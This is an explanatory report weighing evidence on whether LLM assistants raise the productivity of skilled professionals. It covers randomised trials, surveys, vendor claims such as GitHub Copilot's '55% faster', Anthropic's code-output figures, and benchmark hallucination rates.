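# Are large language models a real productivity tool for skilled professionals, or mainly hype?

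## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, draft documents and write software. An LLM assistant is any work tool that runs on such a model, from a chatbot to a program that carries out whole tasks. Programmers, doctors and lawyers now use these assistants at work. People still disagree about how much they help those who were already good at their jobs, partly because "help" can mean several things.

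In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a message he received in January 2026 from a senior software engineer in Silicon Valley about Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software on request. The engineer guessed that a task that would have taken a week now took two days. By contrast, Domenic, who maintains a large open-source project called jsdom, concluded in 2025 that AI had been "a drag on velocity, while subjectively feeling like a speedup", after working through 19 tasks for a research study, about half of them with AI.

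Some months after his first letter, the engineer wrote to Newport again. Features he had built with Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice, and his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened a third time. He had gone back to writing most of his code by hand and was using the model only for tests, throwaway scripts and other narrow tasks.

In the second letter, the engineer questioned what the finished work was worth, but he never withdrew his claim that it took two days, and he may well have finished that fast. Domenic doubted the speed itself, so the letter doesn't quite agree with him. The two men also used different tools, about a year apart, so both could be right.

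### Who counts as a skilled professional

In this report, a skilled professional is someone who could do the task in question well without the tool. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists Autor and Thompson similarly define expertise as a worker's capability to perform specific tasks. By this definition, skill is specific to a person and a task, and a job title doesn't guarantee it. They point out that most professionals also file their own travel expenses, which takes no special training. A tool that files those expenses saves an expert time on a task that doesn't use their expertise.

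Experts are the hard test for an AI assistant because they already have much of what it gives a beginner. The tool has to improve on work that is already fast and accurate, and any time the expert spends explaining the task or checking the answer offsets what it saves. Domenic, for example, had run jsdom since 2012, and said that the jobs without AI only required sitting down and writing code in a project that held no surprises.

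*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) deliberately studied skilled developers working on projects they knew well. It reports the trial Domenic joined, run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Earlier studies had tended to find larger benefits for less experienced workers, and few had looked closely at the highly skilled. Studying such developers limits what a bad result can prove, because a tool that fails to speed them up may still help a newcomer to the same project a great deal.

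### Three meanings of "productive"

The OECD's standard definition of productivity is the ratio of the volume of output to the volume of inputs. This works well for steel, but the volume of a lawyer's or programmer's output is much harder to define. Writers on AI switch between three quantities: time per task, the amount of finished work, and its value. Researchers call the factor by which access to AI improves any of these "uplift", so a claim about uplift means little unless the reader knows which one is meant.

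METR (2026) gives a small example in a note from May. A software engineer works eight hours a day, spending half the time writing documents and half writing pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which other people review before it goes in.) Each document or pull request takes an hour. Then AI doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests but not on documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work.

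| What one counts | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% faster |
| Finished pieces in an eight-hour day | 8 | 12 | 50% more |
| Value, taken as the square root of documents × pull requests | 4 | 5.7 | 41% more |

The formula in the last row assumes that the two products need each other, so pull requests without documents are worth nothing. Other assumptions give other answers. If nobody wanted the four extra pull requests, for example, output would still be up by half but value would be unchanged. METR's report on a 2026 survey gives the realistic example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but matters little to the project. The discussion of surveys covers the general relationship between speed and value, since people most often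 confuse the two there.

Counts of output can mislead too. Becker and colleagues note that AI can raise the number of lines of code or pull requests without any more work getting done, because the code becomes wordier or the programmer splits the same change into smaller pieces. One person's output can also create work for others. According to Berkeley researchers cited in Scientific American, engineers can end up helping co-workers who used AI to produce incomplete software.

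One person can report several of these numbers at once. *How I became a 5x engineer with Claude Code* bases its "5x" on a developer's estimate of how long the same work, at the same quality, would have taken without the tool. The developer puts the gain in finished deliverables at about 1.5x and says the rest went into quality improvements that would not otherwise have been permitted. The developer also admits having no good way to measure what would have happened without the tool.

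### Three meanings of "hype"

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes Placani's definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". This definition covers at least three separate complaints.

The harshest charge is that the tool does not work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call this "AI snake oil". The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* quotes their definition of the term as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised". Murray's *How to spot real value in AI* reports a talk in which Narayanan said that some tools for hiring, lending and criminal justice fail, while other AI tools do exactly what their makers claim. Critics of LLM assistants do not always go this far. Newport thinks AI has left software development in a mess, but he still calls its skill with programming languages "too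 valuable to ignore".

A milder complaint is that the tool works, but less well than advertised. Judging this complaint requires knowing both the promised gain and the measured one. An assistant that saves an expert a tenth of the day is a good tool, but it is also hype if the vendor promised to multiply the expert's output by ten. (The engineer in Newport's story wrote that everyone around him was trying to "10x" their velocity.) The same product can therefore be both a real tool and hype, though a lot of the public argument treats the two as opposites.

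The remaining complaint is that the tool works but the benefit has not arrived. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) examines a similar puzzle about the AI that preceded today's assistants. The technology was impressive, but growth in American output per hour had fallen from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2016. Among the possible explanations, the paper distinguishes "false hopes", where the optimists are wrong, from lags in implementation and restructuring, where the gains are real but don't appear until firms reorganise around the technology. If lags are the cause, optimism about the future and disappointment with the past can both be reasonable.

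False hopes and lags can look identical in today's statistics. A prediction of future gains can't be proven wrong if it has no date, so anyone who defends AI by pointing to lags should explain what is delaying the gains and when the delay should end.

### Three generations of coding tool

The tools have changed faster than the studies of them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts programmers' tools into three generations.

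Autocomplete suggests the next lines as the programmer types. The first widely used product, GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Interactive agents followed in early 2025. The programmer describes a task, then watches and approves as the agent edits several files, runs the code and corrects its mistakes. An autonomous agent works on a task alone. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. Programmers assign it an item from the project's to-do list, and it works on a remote machine and submits a draft pull request. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds of agent has since blurred. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the programmer supervises.

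Chatbots are separate from this sequence. Programmers adopted them quickly after November 2022, usually copying code into and out of the chat. According to Demirer and colleagues, most published estimates of AI's effect on productivity, in programming and elsewhere, still come from studies of chatbots and autocomplete.

A trial of one generation of AI tools cannot show whether the next raises productivity, because the work left for the human is different. With autocomplete, programmers still write every line, only faster, whereas with an autonomous agent they specify the task and then review the agent's work. The study Domenic took part in had people work with AI on one task at a time. Domenic thinks running many agents in parallel is more promising, but the study was not set up to measure that. Models also improve within a generation. Another participant, in *I was one of the developers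 in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found it believable that AI had slowed them down at the time, but much harder to believe of the models available a few months later. Becker and colleagues say their result does not rule out a speedup from future models in the same setting.

The caution also applies to good results. People using autocomplete were not tempted to ship whole features they had never read, and the engineer's two crashes came from a much more capable tool.

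### How a study reaches its number

In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the tool. Becker and colleagues had each programmer list real tasks in advance and forecast how long they would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed or forbidden for each task, and the programmers reported how long they spent. The effect is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI forbidden, minus one. An effect of −50% means that tasks took half as long with AI allowed, 0% that AI made no difference, and +100% that they took twice as long. The published estimate also adjusts for how hard each task looked beforehand. Even when AI was allowed, programmers were free to ignore it if they thought it wouldn't help.

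A person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so a single task reveals little about the tool's effect. One of Domenic's tasks with AI took over four hours against a forecast of 30 minutes, and one without AI took six minutes against a forecast of 20. If a coin flip decides which tasks use AI, such accidents should affect both groups about equally over enough tasks, and the remaining difference is the effect of the tool. But the coin flip covers only the tasks that people submit. In a later METR trial, many programmers held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

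A difference-in-differences study estimates a tool's effect without assigning the tool at random. It compares the change among people who took up the tool with the change over the same months among people who did not. If adopters go from 10 finished changes a month to 16, while the others go from 10 to 12, the adopters' rise is 6, but 2 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 4. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. People may well pick up a new tool just as they get busy, in which case the estimate would wrongly include the extra work they finished because they were busier.

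Demirer and colleagues use a similar method. Because many apparent non-adopters were probably using some AI privately by 2025, they paired each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They then checked that activity within the pairs had followed similar trends before the adoption date, and ran the same analysis on coding tools that contain no AI. These checks make the busy-month explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

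A survey asks people to estimate AI's effect on their own work. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, among other questions, how long last month's work, or work of equal value, would have taken without AI. Each respondent had to compare the actual month with an imagined one, and the survey reports the median answer. A survey costs little and can cover kinds of work that no trial has reached, but it measures what people believe. The answers also depend on the wording, and a question about speed drew larger numbers than questions about value.

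Trials and observational studies usually report an estimated effect with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. METR (2026) gives three examples in a February update. In the early-2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from +2% to +39%. The whole interval is above zero, so the data fit poorly with AI having had no effect, but they fit a trivial slowdown about as well as a severe one. When some of the same programmers took part in the later trial, their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from −38% to +9%. The best estimate is a sizeable speedup, but the interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown.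 For newly recruited programmers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from −15% to +9%.

If a confidence interval includes zero, the study has not established whether the tool helps, hurts or has no effect. The interval accounts only for random variation. If programmers keep the tasks best suited to AI out of a trial, even a narrow interval can miss the tool's true effect on their work.

### The three positions

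People such as iximiuz, an experienced developer, think the gain for experts is real and already large. In *Grounded take on agentic coding*, iximiuz reports output that was unimaginable even in mid-2025. Sceptics such as Marcus think the value is mainly hype. In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus suspects that people may be imagining gains and overlooking costs. Demirer and colleagues argue that the gain is real but the rest of the job limits it, because code written faster still has to wait for the people who review and release it.

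## The case that language models are a real tool for experts

Those who think the gain for experts is real and large have four main arguments. AI agents now complete whole projects that clients used to pay professionals to do. Customers spend heavily on the tools. At least one AI company has multiplied the amount of code its engineers produce. And some respected programmers who used to doubt the tools now rely on them. None of the evidence comes from a controlled trial, and only the argument about code output at AI companies leads to an estimate of the productivity gain.

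### Agents that finish a project alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether an AI agent can do a freelance job from the client's brief to the finished product. It uses 240 projects that people had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields including 3D animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The freelancers had logged an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, so the comparison is with experienced workers.

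An agent gets the brief and the input files and hands in its own version of the project. Three human evaluators independently compare it with the freelancer's version and grade it from 1 to 3, and the majority decides. A 1 means that a reasonable client would not accept the agent's work, a 2 means that it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and a 3 means that it is better overall. The agent's score is the percentage of projects that earn a 2 or a 3, with no partial credit for almost-finished work.

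In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Many failures were crude, with some agents submitting empty files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or nearly a hundred projects, so critics who still cite the 2.5% are describing tools that are a year old.

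An agent that can complete some projects alone does not necessarily save an expert time. Suppose an expert gives every project to the agent first, spends an hour checking the result, and redoes the job from scratch if it fails. On a project that takes the expert 11.5 hours, a success rate of 2.5% raises the average time to 12.2 hours, because the expert still has to redo almost every project. A success rate of 41.3% lowers the average to 7.8 hours, about a third less than without the agent.

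This calculation favors the agent in two ways. It assumes that the agent succeeds as often on long projects as on short ones, but in 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects and earned only 1.2% of the money on offer, so it had mostly succeeded at cheap ones. It also assumes that an hour is enough to spot a bad result. The evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the result with the freelancer's finished version, which an expert at work wouldn't have. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time an expert can often save by repairing a failed draft instead of starting over.

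Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve working with the client or in a team, and back-end programming, which was hard to grade on their web platform. Many experts spend much of their week on this kind of work.

Anthropic has run a test that comes closer to assistance. For *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company took 129 moments from real work sessions when one of its researchers had gone off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. The best model of April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a good one, the model's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. An expert who followed all of its advice would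 abandon many good decisions, so the benefit depends on being able to tell which suggestions to follow.

### What customers pay

One argument is that experts and their employers can tell whether a tool helps them, and would not keep paying for language models if the models didn't help. Some programmers have turned down paid research work because it meant doing some tasks without AI.

AI companies are earning large sums, and more than forecasters expected. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate of sales carried over a full year) by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion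 by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd argues that AI has mostly not been overhyped, because most forecasts underestimated its progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so by less. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still guessed that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The leaders of AI companies were the exception, and exaggerated a little. By Todd's estimate, what they promised within six months took between six and 18.

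AI has exceeded forecasts mostly on test scores and sales. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and they were right. So someone could have badly underestimated the models and still correctly predicted their small effect on the economy.

Revenue is a weak measure of how much AI helps experts. A firm may buy AI because its rivals have, and a subscription that nobody uses brings in as much as one that a lawyer uses all day. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo Global, who sees "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". The payoff may come later than the spending, but then the spending only shows what buyers hope for. Revenue totals also include students and everyone else, not just experts. Renewals by professionals who pay for the tool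 themselves would be much better evidence, because those people have tried it and have no rival firm to copy.

Sceptics who predicted the industry's collapse have a poor record. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu revisits a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a widely cited critic of AI, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Most of that revenue comes from advertising, however, so its growth is very weak evidence about whether an assistant helps a programmer.

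### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so using an earlier year in that period as the baseline would make little difference. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in such figures, but it warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

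In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how large the true gain could be. He asked how many times faster all of Anthropic's researchers would have to work, at everything they do, to match the help they get from AI. This measures uplift in value rather than speed.

Kwa first splits the work into code and everything else, and assumes that each took half of a researcher's time before AI. The value of the work is then the square root of code × everything else, the same formula as in the earlier example of documents and pull requests. If code grows eightfold and everything else stays as it was, the result is:

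value uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The result depends heavily on the exponent, which is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. If the true share had been a third, the formula would give exactly 2.

The square-root formula also assumes something about how well extra code can stand in for other work, and nobody knows whether that is right for AI research. So Kwa repeats the calculation with a more general formula. In it, σ (the elasticity of substitution) is low if more code is of little use without more of everything else, and high if code can replace much of the other work. Let M be the growth in code, g the speedup per hour of coding, β the old share of time spent coding and U the uplift. If researchers divide their time in the best way, then:

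U = [β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M = 8 and β = ½, these equations give the following results. (The middle row is the limit as σ approaches 1, which is the square-root formula.)

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Value uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is almost the same whether or not extra code can replace other work. If extra code is of little use alone, researchers will spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become enormously faster. They then have much more time for everything else. If code can replace other work, they will code for most of the day, and a much smaller speedup explains the same eightfold rise. The two effects cancel partly by luck, because they do so only when code output has grown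 by a factor of about 7.4.

Kwa then allows for AI helping less with important code than with unimportant code. If the speedup on important code is the cube root of the speedup on the rest, the uplift drops to between 2.33 and 2.66. All these figures assume that AI gives no help outside coding. If it also made the other half of the job 1.3 times faster, the first estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

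The argument is weak where it moves from more code to more useful code. The equations assume that researchers write code only when nothing else would help their research more. Kwa concedes that people may also write code because it has become fun, and gives examples from METR of things nobody would have built by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. If enough of the new code is like this, an eightfold rise in code could come with hardly any gain in research.

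AI may also write more lines of code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers' changes were an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code has lengthened by the same factor of 1.83, its real output has grown 4.4 times instead of eight, and the version of the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

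Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the early-2025 trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single number. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code has grown only about 2.5 times, and Rush thinks "the argument falls apart". (The square-root formula would then give an uplift of 1.6.) Rush also questions which people the figure of eight covers, since it is a mean and a few very heavy users can pull it up. If half the contributors had doubled their code and half had multiplied it by 14, the mean would still be eight, but the average uplift by the same formula would be about 2.6 instead of 2.83.

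I.e., the two disagree about the size of a gain that both think is real. Even 1.6 would make AI an extremely good tool.

The speed at which Anthropic's models improve is a better measure of productivity than the amount of code behind them. METR examined that speed over 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

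This fits Kwa's model fairly well. AI progress depends on computing power as well as people, and Kwa estimates that a researcher uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress only 1.77 times as fast. Four-fifths of a doubling is about 1.8. But METR's range is so wide that the match could easily be chance.

Anthropic's researchers are also among the people best placed to benefit from these tools. Much of their work is coding, they get new models before anyone else, and they work with the people who built them. A lawyer or a surgeon should not expect the same productivity multiple.

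### Programmers who changed their minds

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, changed his mind about coding agents within months. In October 2025 he said of agents meant to work like an employee that "they just don't work". He had also found coding agents "net unhelpful" on nanochat, a small project for training a chatbot, because they kept mistaking its unusual code for standard code. By 26 February 2026 he had written, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

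In between, Karpathy went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*. In the post that drew the most attention, at the end of December, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and that AI could make developers "10X more powerful" if they learned to use it properly (Business Today, 2025). He was describing a gain he thought he was missing, though people sometimes repeat the tenfold figure as if he had measured it.

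His change of mind carries some weight because he had publicly taken the opposite view and because he came back to the same project. By March 2026 he had built a system in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, software he started in 2005 that hundreds of people have since worked on. Willison reports that about 120 automated experiments made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks. Anyone can check that result without relying on Lütke's impressions, but it doesn't show how many hours he saved or what the extra speed is worth to Shopify. Liquid also had 974 automated tests to catch the agent's mistakes, and a lot of professional work has nothing comparable.

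Testimony is flawed mainly because people misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Karpathy's later remarks raise other doubts. In June 2026 he wrote that his own demand for software was growing, and listed dashboards and "bespoke single-use apps" among the things one could now ask for. These sound a lot like the barely useful code that worries Kwa. The Decoder reports that he has also admitted he is slowly losing his ability to write code by hand. A programmer in that position will find it harder to work without AI whether or not AI has made the work better.

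Programmers who were won over by AI coding tools also differ on when the tools became useful. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Armin Ronacher (2025) recalls working "almost entirely hands-off" with Claude Code by June 2025, half a year before the tools began to work for Karpathy. The engineer who wrote to Newport, by contrast, went back to coding mostly by hand in 2026.

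## The case that their value is mainly hype

Many of the best-known figures on AI and productivity come from companies that sell AI, and sceptics argue that these companies exaggerate the gains. Sceptics also argue that an expert can't save much time with a tool that makes things up.

### Little value, or less than advertised

Ed Zitron comes closest to denying that the tools have any value. He runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who says Zitron's default position is that AI "has little use".

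Zitron's argument in *Why Are We Still Doing This?* is mostly financial. He suggests that executives say things about AI in the hope that people will repeat them, and asks "where's the money?" By his count in early 2026, Anthropic had taken in $5 billion since its founding and spent $10 billion on computing alone. (By that September its sales were running at around $65 billion a year.) Losses on that scale can sink a company, but they are weak evidence about whether its product works. If a vendor charges less than the service costs to run, the customer is getting a bargain. The risk for professionals is that the price later rises from, say, $20 a month to $500, and the assistant is no longer worth having.

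Zitron has also claimed that the models stopped improving. Luu quotes him saying in January 2026 that they were "basically the same as they were a year ago". According to Karpathy, coding agents had begun to work a month earlier. Luu adds that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, makes a milder claim. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) complains that the models are unreliable and follow instructions poorly, and that companies have rehired people after making extravagant claims about AI. He allows that the models may be improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

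Marcus's headlines are harsher than his position. eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Was a Scam* (2026) reports that he titled a February post "Turns out Generative AI was a scam", then added in brackets that it was at least very far from what people had cracked it up to be. The post discusses a Goldman Sachs calculation that investment in AI added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. That calculation concerns spending on AI, so it has little bearing on whether a programmer gets more done with it. When a reader asked him to stop calling coding a practical use, Marcus replied that it would be "intellectually dishonest to say there is no value for coders".

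The reader, a software developer, made a better argument than the headline. A model's output is never certain to be right, so the programmer has to check every line, and understanding someone else's code takes longer than writing one's own. The usual advice when the code is wrong is to write a more specific prompt, but a perfectly specific prompt would be as long as the program, so the programmer might as well write the program.

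Both steps of the argument have exceptions. Automated tests can do much of the checking, as they did for Lütke's Liquid, and a prompt only has to be specific about what the programmer cares about. Another reader cited Ladybird, a web browser that programmers used AI to translate from one programming language to another in weeks rather than months. This is close to an ideal case, because the old code specifies exactly what the new code should do and programmers can test the new code against it. The argument is much stronger where there are few tests and the details matter. Even the reader who made it agreed that an LLM can answer a specific question faster than a search through documents.

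Rachel Andrew, who has worked on the web since 1996, objects to the size of the claims made for AI and to how few people check them. In *Where's the holistic AI productivity data?* (2026), she says she has watched companies adopt AI for two years and has rarely seen one try to measure what it costs them. She does say that a skilled person can speed up certain work without losing quality, and that she has done so herself. But she can do this because she notices when the tool goes off track and reviews its output as she would a very junior writer's.

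### How "55% faster" grew

One of the most repeated numbers in the field comes from an early trial of GitHub Copilot, the autocomplete tool. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Under the instructions, the server had to turn a text request into a text response but didn't need to handle real network traffic.

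The Copilot trial ran in May and June 2022, just before the tool's general release. Researchers hired 95 freelancers through Upwork, mostly from India and Pakistan, with an average of six years' experience. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it, though everyone could still search the internet. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The task counted as finished when the code passed 12 automated tests.

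Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

The slogan "55% faster" understates the result of the Copilot trial, because someone who needs 55.8% less time works 2.26 times as fast. The confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to about nine times as fast. The trial is decent evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how much.

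The study is also weak evidence about experts. Peng and colleagues found signs that less experienced programmers gained more. They did not study the quality of the code, and they warned that large projects with many contributors might give different results. Three of the four worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and that is a good reason to want an independent replication. (The fourth, Mert Demirer of MIT, later co-wrote the 2026 study that sorts coding tools into generations.) Still, timing the work and checking it with 12 tests left little room for wishful thinking.

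The 55% figure first appeared in GitHub's *Research* (2022), a September blog post that described the task and gave the confidence interval. Five months later, GitHub (2023) omitted both from its post launching Copilot for business customers, which said that Copilot had "transformed developer productivity for more than one million people" and helped developers code "up to 55% faster". The figure was an average for 70 people on one task, but the launch post presented it as an upper limit for a million people whom nobody had timed.

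On a call for investors in October 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Copilot was increasing developer productivity "by up to 55%" (Microsoft, 2023). But a programmer who writes code twice as fast is not twice as productive, because the job also includes other work, such as meetings. Peng and colleagues had also treated coding speed as productivity when they wrote about what "a 55.8% increase in productivity" would mean for the American economy.

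Microsoft makes the boldest version of the claim in a training page, *GitHub Copilot, your AI pair programmer*. It promises "55% faster overall developer productivity" and refers to research on "real-world projects and tasks". It lists the figure among benefits developers have reported since Copilot's launch, although the trial ended before then. The page also describes Copilot's autonomous agent, which came out in May 2025, so Microsoft was still using a 2022 result to promote a very different product.

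People outside Microsoft also repeated the 55% figure. Futurum Group's *GitHub CoPilot Research* cites it alongside GitHub's estimate that AI coding tools could add more than $1.5 trillion to global GDP. GitHub assumes that 45 million programmers each become 30% more productive and counts this as 15 million extra programmers, although 30% of 45 million is 13.5 million. An academic review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), says that developers "completed tasks 55% faster", with "tasks" in the plural, and treats this as proof that Copilot works.

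Copilot may still have been useful, even though the slogan was inflated. The same review describes a six-week experiment at ANZ, a bank that doesn't sell Copilot, in which the group with Copilot finished its tasks 42% faster than the control group. At another company, ZoomInfo, Copilot helped with routine code but struggled with logic specific to the field, where an expert's knowledge matters most.

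### What Microsoft could show for Copilot

Microsoft also sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work built into Word, Excel and its other programs. The National Advertising Division (2025), the American advertising industry's own watchdog, looked into the claims for it and closed the case on 30 May 2025.

Microsoft had advertised that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster, and that customers could expect a return of 112% to 457% over three years. It withdrew these claims and two others during the inquiry, in what it called the ordinary course of business. The watchdog therefore never judged them, and its decision doesn't show whether the figures were accurate.

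Microsoft's remaining productivity statistic was that 67% of users "say they are more productive" over the course of six weeks, rising to 70% by ten weeks and 75% after that. Its evidence was a survey in which 885 people who used Copilot at work rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The watchdog found that the survey measured how productive people felt and was a poor fit for a claim with such precise percentages and time periods, even one worded as what users "say." It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis.

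The watchdog also worried that people may say Copilot makes them productive because they know it is supposed to. After the GitHub Copilot trial, for example, Peng and colleagues asked the group that had used the tool how much it had sped them up, and the control group how much it would have. Both groups said 35% on average, even though the control group had never used it and had only watched a one-minute video.

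Another reason to doubt the rise from 67% to 75% is that the survey compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, although the advertisement makes it sound as if the same users became more productive over the weeks. If those who found Copilot useless gave up early, the percentage would rise without anyone becoming more productive.

The watchdog did accept that Copilot can summarise documents and draft text, which Microsoft demonstrated. It also accepted that Microsoft didn't need to advertise the length limits (about 80,000 words for a summary and 3,000 for a rewrite), because the company's data showed that few users reached them. But it objected to the word "seamlessly", since users had to copy text from the chat window into Word by hand. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it.

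Microsoft could easily prove that Copilot writes summaries, but its only evidence that they save time, at least for the claim it chose to defend, was users' opinions. A summary that the reader has to check against the original may save no time.

### Models that guess

How much checking an expert has to do depends on whether the model admits when it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking models difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as:

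hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes questions the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the full answer. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. At maximum effort, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

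A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, getting about 65 out of 100 questions right and 17 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, with about 59 right and 5 wrong. Claude answers more questions correctly, but a user who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has to check more than 80 answers to find the 17 mistakes, and for many experts the extra correct answers would not be worth that work.

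The sceptics are right that this is a serious problem. But one leading model guesses about 15 times as often as another, so it is hard to make this a case against LLM assistants in general. The questions are also harder than most that come up at work, since Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy. And they test recall, whereas a lawyer who wants a contract summarised gives the model the contract.

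The models have improved as well. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later is not directly comparable, because the firm had changed the questions in between.

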